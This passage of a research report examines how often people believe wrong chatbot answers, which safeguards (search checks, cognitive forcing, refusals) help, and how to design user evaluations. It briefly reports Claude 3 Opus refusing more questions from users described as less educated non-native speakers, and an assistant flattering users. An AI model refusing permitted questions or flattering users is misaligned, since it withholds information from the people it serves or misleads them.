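| Same error rate, correction and severity in every fifth | – | Assumed |
| All four disadvantages of the worst-off tenth | 2, 1.2, 90% against 80%, and 2 | Assumed |

The measured 80% was the average for everyone, but the calculation applies it to people with average trust, which gives an overall rate of only 75%. For the overall rate to be about 80%, people with average trust would have to accept 85%. The most trusting fifth's share would then fall from 26% to about 24%.

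The odds ratios for trust may also be too high because participants rated their trust after the puzzles. Shaw and Nave's statistical model allowed for differences between people that none of their questionnaires explained, and an odds ratio from such a model tends to overstate how much acceptance differs between high-trust and low-trust groups as a whole. So people may well differ in vulnerability by more than these fifths suggest, but in ways that a trust questionnaire wouldn't measure.

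The share of experimental puzzles for which people opened a chat window is also a weak guide to how often they ask an assistant for help in daily life. There is some evidence that models give certain users worse answers and that chatbot use differs between groups, but it doesn't establish the multipliers of 1.2 and 2 for the disadvantaged tenth. The biggest gap is severity, because the experiments record whether people accepted a wrong answer but not how much it would have harmed them.

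## Which safeguards work, and should they be aimed at particular users?

Safeguards work best when they show people outside evidence. Warnings and confidence labels help much less, and trusting users are the least likely to use an optional check. It generally makes more sense to match safeguards to the question than to the user, because questions differ far more in how much harm a wrong answer can do than users differ in how readily they believe it.

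### Warnings and confidence labels

Most assistants display a reminder that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that such warnings alone are unlikely to make people sceptical enough.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels against a different fault, an assistant's habit of flattering users and taking their side. Detailed labels changed what people thought of the assistant, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice. Labels may even make people wrongly feel they understand the system, and earlier studies link that feeling to greater reliance. Flattery works partly by making people feel understood, so labels might work better against factual errors such as a wrong date. But the general warning Spearing and colleagues tested didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims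 either.

A label on each answer could be more useful than a general warning, because it could tell people which answers to doubt. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, which was right for some participants and wrong for others. The questions were about a houseplant, a physics problem and the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

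Most participants also saw an indicator of how far to trust the answer, such as a "high confidence" label, a percentage or icons for the sources. Those who saw some sign of confidence rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. The labels therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were very small.

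High-confidence labels raised belief in right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so they help people tell the two apart only if the labels are accurate. With perfect labels, the gap in belief between right and wrong answers would have been about 0.3 points, or a third of a standard deviation.

The indicators had no effect on trust once participants learned whether the answer was right. This doesn't count against them, because by then a label had nothing left to add. It matters more that no indicator clearly changed accuracy ratings compared with showing none. (Participants were judging somebody else's question, though, and might have paid more attention to a label on their own prescription.)

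Warren and colleagues also found that the eight users they interviewed disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One woman thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. For users like her, a high-confidence label on a wrong answer could do more harm than no label.

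### Checking against outside evidence

Search results helped people much more in *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 560 American adults. Each participant rated the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of it.

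| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly wrong | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

The gap between accuracy ratings for right and slightly wrong answers roughly doubled, from 0.32 points without search results to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Ratings of right answers didn't fall, so the results helped people tell the answers apart rather than just making them more suspicious. People's ratings of right answers also rose when they searched for themselves, but not when they were given results.

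The conditions were favourable, since about nine in ten search results contained a correct answer. The experiment also can't show how many people would search if they had the choice. People rated the assistant slightly lower overall when they had search results (3.3 out of 5 instead of 3.6), which gives companies a reason not to make its errors easier to see.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar let some participants choose whether to check an AI's answer. Each of the 477 participants sent one ready-made question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, in one case that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants had no way to check the answer, some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check it, and some had to click the button before continuing.

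According to McVerry, the icon alone wasn't enough, since trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and those who checked were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of people checked when it was optional, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with, so their lower trust doesn't prove that the button worked. The required check is better evidence because everyone in that group had to click. The assistant was always wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a check would also preserve trust in right answers, though the search experiment suggests that it can.

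### Who skips an optional check

In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. There was a web search button next to the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two people consulted an ordinary website for every question, and 63 never did. People checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person, and trust in chatbots was the clearest predictor.

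The published coefficients imply, very roughly, that people with average trust consulted a website for 57% of questions, compared with 37% for people one standard deviation more trusting and 75% for people one standard deviation less trusting. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants rated their trust afterwards, which may exaggerate the link between trust and checking.

An optional check can therefore help everybody and still leave trusting users further behind. In the calculation based on Shaw and Nave's first study, people one standard deviation below average in trust accepted 54% of wrong answers, and people one standard deviation above accepted 93%. Suppose that a check exposes 80% of the errors people would otherwise have accepted. Then:

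**errors still accepted = errors accepted without a check × (1 − share checked × 0.8)**

| | Less trusting user | More trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without a check | 54% | 93% |
| Share of answers checked, if optional | 75% | 37% |
| Accepted with an optional check | 22% | 65% |
| Accepted with a required check | 11% | 19% |

The more trusting user accepts 1.7 times as many errors as the less trusting one without the optional check, and three times as many with it. These figures combine two experiments, so they only illustrate the problem.

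The 80% is also too high for difficult questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites didn't give more correct answers. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, such as the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Making people check answers to questions like these would take up their time without helping much.

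(The familiarity that went with more errors in this experiment was familiarity with a question's topic, not with chatbots. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, with an odds ratio of about 1.5 per standard deviation, although they checked no more often. Teaching people about AI might therefore help them judge what they find.)

Users are probably reluctant to check answers largely because checking takes effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less work than doing the task unaided. This favours showing the relevant source passage next to the claim. The users Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred such excerpts to bare links because they took less effort to check.

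### Making people think first

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers tested designs that interrupt people before they accept a computer's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 Americans pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation right away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the advice. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing.

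When the AI was wrong, only 8% of people who saw its advice right away picked the right ingredient, compared with 27% of those in the forcing designs and 49% of people without any AI. The forcing designs reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

Across all the questions, however, the forcing designs made no clear difference, with 57% of answers correct compared with 56%. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, these averages imply that people did about five percentage points worse with forcing when the AI was right. This rough estimate suggests that forcing made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

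The study is best known for finding that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. The results were more mixed for questions the AI got wrong.

| | High need for cognition, no forcing | High, with forcing | Low need for cognition, no forcing | Low, with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
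| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also picked the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Forcing raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient by 21 points in the high group and 17 points in the low group. The groups differed most clearly in finding the best replacement, where only the high group improved significantly. But a significant gain in only one group doesn't show that the gains differ, and Buçinca and colleagues didn't report testing the difference directly.

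People who enjoy thinking also followed the AI's wrong choice more often than people who dislike it, with and without forcing. Those who dislike thinking made more mistakes of their own instead. A company that aimed this safeguard at that group would have missed the people who copied the AI most.

Later results conflict. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that encouraged people to reflect on how they were using an assistant. People differed enormously in how readily they handed over a task, and those with a low need for cognition did it more. But there was no evidence that the feedback's effect depended on need for cognition or trust in AI.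 If a safeguard helps everyone about equally, aiming it at one group has no advantage and leaves the others without it.

Participants in the 2021 study also gave their lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. A company that chose safeguards by user satisfaction would probably drop the most effective ones.

### Declining to answer

An assistant can also avoid a fabricated answer by admitting that it doesn't know. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults 18 questions each. The assistant refused none, two or four of them, and half of the answers it gave were wrong.

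People were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with refusals. They were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. On a five-point scale, an unexplained refusal scored about 1.2. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when there were only two refusals, but made no clear difference when there were four.

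Refusals didn't make people believe the assistant's other answers more, so users didn't take them as a sign that it answered only when it was sure. Refusals didn't lower people's overall rating of the assistant either, which suggests that a company can let its assistant refuse some questions. But people with a high need for closure, who want definite answers, rated an assistant that never refused 0.4 points higher out of 5.

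People with a high need for closure were also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy ratings for right and wrong answers differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. Giving this group more definite answers because they like such answers would therefore expose them to more errors, which they are worse at spotting. The researchers recommend changing how the assistant explains its uncertainty to these users while keeping the same standard for answering.

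### The same protection for everyone

If safeguards apply to everyone, nobody has to identify the vulnerable users. Universal safeguards also suit a problem that affects nearly everyone. In the calculation based on Shaw and Nave's experiments, the most trusting fifth of users accounted for only 26% to 32% of accepted errors.

The best universal measures take no effort from users. A more accurate model or an assistant that searches for evidence before answering protects even people who would never click on anything. The benefit of a plainer tone is less clear. In *The Decision to Verify*, a chatbot that used emojis and emotional language doubled the odds that people agreed with its wrong answers. But it seems to have increased agreement with right answers by nearly as much, so a plainer tone would make people warier of its answers in general without helping them tell which ones are wrong.

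Safeguards that take effort are hard to justify for every question. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of answers wrong, users would accept 80% of those errors, and a required 30-second check exposes 80% of the errors they would have accepted. For 1,000 answers, users would spend over eight hours on checks and avoid 32 errors, or about 16 minutes per error. That time is worth spending on drug doses but not on film trivia. People would probably also start clicking through the check without reading it.

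### Protection that depends on the question

A company can save the costly measures for questions where an error could do serious damage. The same reasoning gives a rule for when an assistant should decline to answer. Let p be the chance that its answer is wrong, B the benefit if the user accepts a right answer, and H the harm if the user accepts a wrong one. If a refusal leaves the user no better or worse off, the assistant should refuse when:

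**p > (R × B) ÷ (R × B + W × H)**

Here R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers that the user would accept. In Shaw and Nave's first study, these were about 93% and 80%. For each level of user trust, the table gives the error rate above which refusing is better.

| Harm of a wrong answer, compared with the benefit of a right one | Less trusting user (accepts 54% of wrong answers) | Average user (80%) | More trusting user (93%) |
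|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| 20 times as large | 7.9% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 times as large | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

For the average user, the threshold falls from 54% to about 1% as the stakes rise. At any level of stakes, the thresholds for the less trusting and more trusting users differ by less than a factor of two. In the table, both accept 93% of right answers. If the less trusting user accepts fewer in practice, which seems likely, the difference is even smaller. An assistant can therefore set its standard mostly from the stakes, even if it has no information about the user's credulity.

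Users also seem to care more about knowing when a chatbot is uncertain if the stakes are high. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence in health advice, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and 42% for games. About 39% said that high stakes led them to double-check. But their caution may not help them spot errors. In the main experiment, participants rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than other answers, but showed no sign of being better at telling right medical answers from wrong ones.

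An assistant can't always tell from a question how much depends on the answer. A wrong answer about whether grapefruit juice is good for you would matter little to most people, but it could harm someone who takes certain statins. An assistant that sorts questions by topic would miss this difference. It could instead ask whether the user takes any medicines, or add a sentence about statins for everyone who asks.

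Extra caution can also deprive people of information, and those who can't afford a doctor would lose the most from an assistant that refused medical questions. This is a strong objection to frequent refusals but a weak one to other measures the assistant could take when the stakes are high, such as searching more thoroughly, quoting the source and stating what would change the answer. The formula also assigns no harm to a refusal. If the user would otherwise guess or trust a less reliable website, the assistant should accept a higher risk of error than the table suggests before refusing.

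### Protection that depends on the user

Some people may need more help than others with the same question. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might suit people with a low need for cognition, who liked the forcing designs no less than ordinary explanations. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a consistent safety gap for highly vulnerable users across the models and subjects it tested, and overall safety scores hid this gap. Advice that is harmless for most people can be dangerous for somebody with an eating disorder or heavy debts.

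That is a good argument for using what people disclose about their circumstances. If a user mentions that she is pregnant, the assistant should consider this when she asks about a medicine, because pregnancy changes both the right answer and the harm a wrong one could do. The argument is much weaker for software that infers gullibility from someone's spelling or habits.

Such software would often be wrong. Even a direct questionnaire about trust would miss more than half of the accepted errors, and guesses based on conversations may well do worse. Wrong guesses might hardly matter if the protection is mild, such as an extra link to a source, but the company could then give it to everyone without guessing.

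Privacy is a more serious problem. To infer that people are credulous, confused or bad with numbers, a company has to build a record of their weaknesses, which would be valuable to advertisers and fraudsters. It could limit the risk by deleting the inference after each conversation, or by letting users switch on extra protection. The second option protects privacy better, but trusting users may be the least likely to choose it, just as they are the least likely to use an optional check.

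Many people would also find it condescending to get a simplified or heavily hedged answer because of their age or their English. Some might welcome it if they had agreed to it, such as a man with early dementia whose daughter sets up the assistant with him. Without consent, a company would at least have to tell people that it was treating them differently, and few would like the reason.

The worst outcome of targeting safeguards is that people judged to be vulnerable get less information. Something like this happened unintentionally in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus refused more questions from users described as less educated non-native speakers. A company could guard against this by varying the wording between users but not the facts. Plainer language and a worked example could help people with low literacy or numeracy without withholding information, and anyone else could ask for the same version.

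Aiming a safeguard at particular users requires evidence that it works better for them. Most research shows only that some people accept more errors than others. The few tests of whether safeguards help some people more than others have produced small, conflicting or null results, so there is currently little basis for matching safeguards to personality.

### What the main assistants do

Age is the main user trait that AI companies act on. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In January 2026 it began using software in ChatGPT that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how old the account is and when the person is active. For users classified as under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm. Adults who are misclassified can prove their age to regain full access. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s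 to use its Claude app, and closes accounts it finds they are using.

These measures address harmful content, not false content. A 15-year-old and her mother may get different answers about a dangerous online challenge, but there is no reason to expect the daughter's answer about a person's birthday to be more accurate. Google came closer to a safeguard against fabrication in 2023, when it opened Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to teenagers. The first time a teenager asked a factual question, Bard automatically compared its answer with search results. Google planned to extend this to all new users.

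With adults, companies mostly respond to signs of a crisis, such as talk of suicide, by directing the person to a helpline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't appear to have announced any safeguard for people with low numeracy, low health literacy or too much trust in AI. Companies change these policies often, so this may be out of date.

### Two European rules

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies even if the company did not intend this effect.

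Even so, the ban will rarely cover a fabricated answer. An assistant that invents a drug dose for anyone who asks isn't obviously exploiting a particular vulnerability. High trust in AI and a dislike of effortful thinking aren't among the vulnerabilities the ban lists, and low numeracy counts only if it results from one of those listed. Many errors also do too little harm to qualify. The ban fits better if, for example, a company designs a chatbot to press confused elderly people into bad investments.

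Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is too weak even for therapy chatbots, where the danger is more obvious. The Act recognises harm that builds up over time, but he doubts it will prevent harm from months of seemingly insignificant conversations. He also considers its transparency rules insufficient, because people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine, and labels may even deepen their trust. The experiments on warning labels give some support to his doubts about disclosure, though they tested different harms.

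EU consumer law comes closer to the idea of a credulous user. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the test is normally a practice's effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful. The test becomes the effect on an average member of a clearly identifiable group if that group is particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, the practice is likely to distort only that group's economic behaviour, and the business could reasonably have foreseen this.

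"Credulity" could cover people who trust AI too much, but questionnaires pick them out so poorly that they may not form a clearly identifiable group. The word "only" is also a difficulty because a fluent false answer misleads many ordinary people too, so a court might not need the special test.

The directive also covers only commercial practices, meaning conduct connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. It would probably cover a shop's chatbot that invents a returns policy, but probably not a general assistant that gives the wrong date for a battle. It would, however, cover the company's advertising about that assistant's accuracy. Outside the EU, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, and he didn't have to show that he was unusually vulnerable.

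The vulnerable-group test is based on how a practice would affect a typical member of the group, so a business doesn't need to find out which of its customers are credulous. An AI company could apply the same idea by testing its safeguards on people who trust AI too much or struggle with numbers, then giving everyone the version that works for those people.

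## Which users should an evaluation include?

An evaluation should include real people from the main groups that use the assistant, with extra recruits from any group that may be more vulnerable, such as people who score low on a health literacy test. Online panels have too few people with little schooling, little English or weak computer skills. Language models playing users can help testers find problems, but they can't yet show how often real people would believe a wrong answer.

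### Why accuracy isn't enough

A model's accuracy on test questions doesn't measure how often it misleads people, because that also depends on what share of its errors users accept. Suppose one assistant is wrong 5% of the time, but users accept only a fifth of its errors because most of them look odd. It misleads users with 1% of its answers. Another is wrong only 3% of the time, but users accept 80% of its errors, so it misleads them with 2.4% of its answers, more than twice the rate of the less accurate assistant.

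Test questions also tend to contain all the relevant facts, but real patients have to work out which symptoms to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied what happens when ordinary people use a chatbot for medical problems. In autumn 2024 they recruited 1,298 British adults, chosen to match the country's demographics. Each participant imagined having one or two of ten medical problems. For each one, they named the conditions that might explain it and chose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

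Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the problems directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each human participant.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
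|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost in both directions during the conversations. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full description. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. About half of the participants who had seen a relevant condition did not include one in their final answer.

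Participants were also bad at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were on the list, so participants did little better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

The models' scores on medical exam questions didn't predict how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions as the users' problems. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding problem right.

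The trial didn't measure how often people believe fabricated answers, because it counted a participant who never saw the right condition the same as one who believed a wrong one. The models it tested are also old. Newer ones know more and may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores will lead to better results for real users.

### Who is missing from online panels

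Bean and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Most of the recent experiments on AI errors use a panel of this kind. Researchers can select panel members to match the population's ages and sexes, but the 75-year-olds on a panel may still not be typical of people their age.

Registering with a Qualtrics survey panel requires intermediate computer skills, reliable internet access and the ability to buy things online, according to *Health Literacy, Digital Health Literacy, and COVID-19 Pandemic Attitudes and Behaviors*. The political scientist Munger reports that very few people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are over 65, and that everyone recruited there has a minimum level of digital literacy that many internet users lack.

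The older people who do join crowdsourcing platforms are not typical of their age group. *Recruiting older adult participants through crowdsourcing platforms* (2022) found that those on Mechanical Turk and Prolific were generally healthy, well educated and active users of technology. In *Older adults' experience with virtual conversational agents for health data collection*, Prolific participants aged 60 or over rated their online health skills at 33.6 out of 40 on average, compared with 30.9 in an earlier sample of 866 older adults.

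Recruiting users from a panel can distort comparisons between groups as well as averages. A 75-year-old who finds computers difficult is unlikely to join a panel, but a 25-year-old who reads poorly might. If difficulty with computers makes people easier to mislead, comparing old and young panel members could hide or even reverse a real difference between old and young users.

In *The Readability Study*, Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024) tested health leaflets on 2,235 Australians and made sure about half had no university degree. Even so, only 1.5% had no qualifications, and 93% spoke English at home. Participants had to read English and pass an attention check, which may have removed more of the weak readers.

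But the panel did include many people with low health literacy. Participants read a made-up medicine label and answered four questions about it, and 631 of them (28%) got at least two wrong. When asked how confident they were about filling in medical forms, only 209 gave an answer that counted as low literacy. Even if all 209 were among those 631, the self-rating would have missed two thirds of the people the test identified. So testers can find people with low health literacy on a panel, but they have to use a test rather than rely on self-ratings.

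To include people whom panels can't reach, testers could recruit through clinics, libraries and adult literacy classes, explain the task aloud, and let people use their own phones and languages. The sample only needs to represent people who see the assistant's answers, including those who own a phone but no computer and those who see AI answers only in search results. It can leave out people who never go online.

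### Evaluations that add a user profile

The easiest way to take users into account is to describe them to whoever scores the answers. *Safe for Whom?* did this for health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary people with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without the profile and once with it.

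The same answers scored about 5 when judged without a user profile and about 3 when judged for highly vulnerable people. Including up to five facts about the person in the question improved the advice but didn't fully close the gap, even when professionals chose the facts most relevant to safety.

This method can show that reasonable general advice is dangerous for a particular person. It doesn't show whether that person would believe or follow the advice, so it measures severity more than acceptance. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The professionals were told to give highly vulnerable people several problems at once, and the researchers didn't systematically compare the AI judge's scores with experts' scores. The judge may have marked answers down partly because the profile made the person sound fragile.

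Poole-Dayan and colleagues put a biography of the user before the question. This tests whether the assistant treats people differently, but it doesn't measure whether users believe the answers.

### Simulated users

Other evaluations have a language model play the user. Testers write a description of a person, and the model talks to the assistant as that person. This costs little and avoids exposing vulnerable people to harmful replies. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), for example, testers can pause a conversation when the chatbot refuses a request, then compare what happens if the simulated teenager accepts the refusal with what happens if the teenager argues. *SIM-UT* (2026) tests health chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India, with cases such as a person who mentions emergency symptoms while asking about diet.

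Simulations are most useful for finding out how well an assistant handles different ways of talking. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) generated 500 conversations between simulated patients and a tool that helps people with depression choose a drug. A patient with limited health literacy might say "my morning pill for my nerves" where another would name the drug and dose. The tool's first choice of medical term was correct 82% of the time for patients with proficient literacy but only 48% of the time for those with limited literacy, and its recommendations were also worse for the second group. The gap could be larger or smaller for real patients, who may not talk like the simulated ones.

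Simulated users can show which kinds of conversation go wrong. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated people with conditions such as depression or psychosis. The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and newer models generally did better than older ones. However, the simulated users had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so the results don't show how often real patients get them.

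Simulations are much weaker evidence about belief, because testers often decide in advance how the user will react. *DischargeBench* (2026) describes a patient with low health literacy as misinterpreting dosing intervals and nodding to hide confusion. *Ask or Answer* (2026) instructs simulated users with strong beliefs to be sceptical of correction. If these simulated users misread a dose or reject a correction, they are only following their instructions.

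Without such instructions, models are bad at imitating people who lack knowledge. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models playing Norwegian fifth-graders got almost every reading question right, while real pupils averaged 69%. Random guessing came closer than the models to the spread of the pupils' scores. A model that can state the right dose may be equally bad at imitating someone who doesn't know it.

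*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found a related fault in simulated students, which changed their wrong answers about equally often whether or not the teacher's feedback was relevant. Simulated users like these lack discernment, but for reasons that have little to do with real people.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested most directly whether language models can stand in for real users. They repeated, with models in place of people, an earlier experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Real people relied on strongly worded answers 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, and on weakly worded ones 6% to 15% of the time. One model never relied on any answer, while another relied on even the weakly worded ones 66% to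 93% of the time. The most accurate model still differed from real people by 22.5 percentage points on average.

Wang and Hu used fairly small, downloadable models, and stronger ones might do better. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which compared simulated social survey answers with real ones, found that size alone didn't help. All four models exaggerated the differences between groups, the larger ones at least as much as the smallest. For example, politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real respondents' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. When the researchers used the simulated answers to choose which group to target, the gaps between groups were two to four times too large.

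An evaluation with simulated users could therefore make harm look concentrated in a few groups when it is widespread. Chen and colleagues studied attitudes, not reactions to AI errors. But *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations of belief in misinformation, which overstated the importance of people's attitudes and neglected their social networks.

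Simulations may also be least accurate for the people an evaluation most needs to include. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete tasks with an AI agent, such as returning a purchase, and compared their success with that of simulated users. The table shows the results for American speakers of standard English and of African American English.

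| | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 39% |
| Tasks completed, aged 55 or over | 52% | 33% |
| Average error of the simulation | 12 points | 20 points |

Age alone would have been a misleading guide here. Success rose slightly with age among speakers of standard English and fell among speakers of African American English, so testers need to look at some combinations of characteristics too. (The lowest figure comes from only 22 people, which shows how quickly the numbers run out.)

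Simulated users can make a system look better than it is for any group of real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave too much positive feedback, so AI agents succeeded more often with them. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated users did better than real ones, and their results hardly varied. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did. How often they named a relevant condition was unrelated to how often real people did.

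### How many people to recruit

Suppose testers suspect that people with low health literacy accept 90% of wrong answers and everyone else accepts 80%. They want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. If each person judges one wrong answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates:

**people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

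This gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 196 people in each group. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 85% against 80%, would require about 900 in each.

If a fifth of users have low health literacy, a simple random sample needs about 980 people to include 196 of them. If testers instead recruit 196 people with low health literacy and 196 other users, they need only 392. This is called oversampling because people with low health literacy make up half of the sample but only a fifth of users.

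Oversampling saves less if testers care only about the difference between the groups. A random sample of about 510 would detect that difference equally well, since its 408 other users would make up for having just 102 people with low literacy. But its estimate for the low-literacy group would have a margin of error of about 6 points instead of 4. Oversampling also requires testers to screen about 980 people to find the 196 with low literacy, although a four-question test takes far less time than the whole experiment.

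An oversampled group distorts the overall result unless testers correct for it. The raw average in this sample is 85%, halfway between 90% and 80%. Weighting each group by its true share gives:

**overall acceptance = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%**

Each person with low literacy gets a weight of 0.4, and each other person gets a weight of 1.6. This makes the overall figure slightly less certain, with a margin of error of 4.6 points instead of the 3.8 that a simple random sample of 392 would give.

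The right weights depend on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The 82% describes the average user. If people with low literacy each ask twice as many questions as other users, and the same share of the answers they get are wrong, they see a third of all wrong answers, and users overall accept 83% of the wrong answers they see.

### Several answers from one person

Testers often ask each person several questions to save money. But someone who believes the first wrong answer is more likely to believe the next, so a second judgement from the same person adds less information than one from a new person. Twenty people who each judge ten wrong answers may therefore be too few for one of the groups above, even if 200 people who each judge one would be enough.

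The loss depends on how alike one person's judgements are. Let ρ be 0 if they are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if each person always accepts or always rejects. Then:

**effective number of judgements = total judgements ÷ [1 + (judgements per person − 1) × ρ]**

If ρ is 0.3, the 200 judgements provide as much information as 200 ÷ 3.7, or about 54, independent ones. These 20 people could never provide as much information as 67 people answering one question each, however many questions they answered. Asking each person several questions still helps, because 73 people answering ten questions each would provide about as much information as 196 people answering one.

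The trial by Bean and colleagues has a mild version of this problem because its main tests treated the 600 responses in each group as independent, although many participants gave two. With the same ρ of 0.3, the margins of error should be about 12% wider, which wouldn't change the main findings. Seshadri and colleagues gave each person four tasks and used a statistical model that accounts for the similarity between responses from the same person.

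Having each person judge both right and wrong answers can make some comparisons more precise, because the difference between their judgements of the two is unaffected by how trusting they are in general. This is a good way to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but an evaluation still needs enough people from each group.

The questions in an evaluation are a sample, just as the participants are. In Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, over three times as many participants believed the wrong advice about a headache as believed the wrong advice about heartburn. An evaluation that used only one of these pieces of advice would have given a very different result, however many people took part. Testers need a variety of wrong answers, preferably ones the assistant actually gave, and an analysis that accounts for differences between questions as well as between people.

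### What to report

A useful report would give each group's results for right and wrong answers separately, with the uncertainty. The table shows an example for the 392 people above, supposing each judged one right and one wrong answer. The figures are invented, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Low tested health literacy | Everyone else | All users, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
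| Accepted the right answer | 92% (88–96) | 95% (92–98) | 94% (92–97) |
| Accepted the wrong answer | 90% (86–94) | 80% (74–86) | 82% (77–87) |
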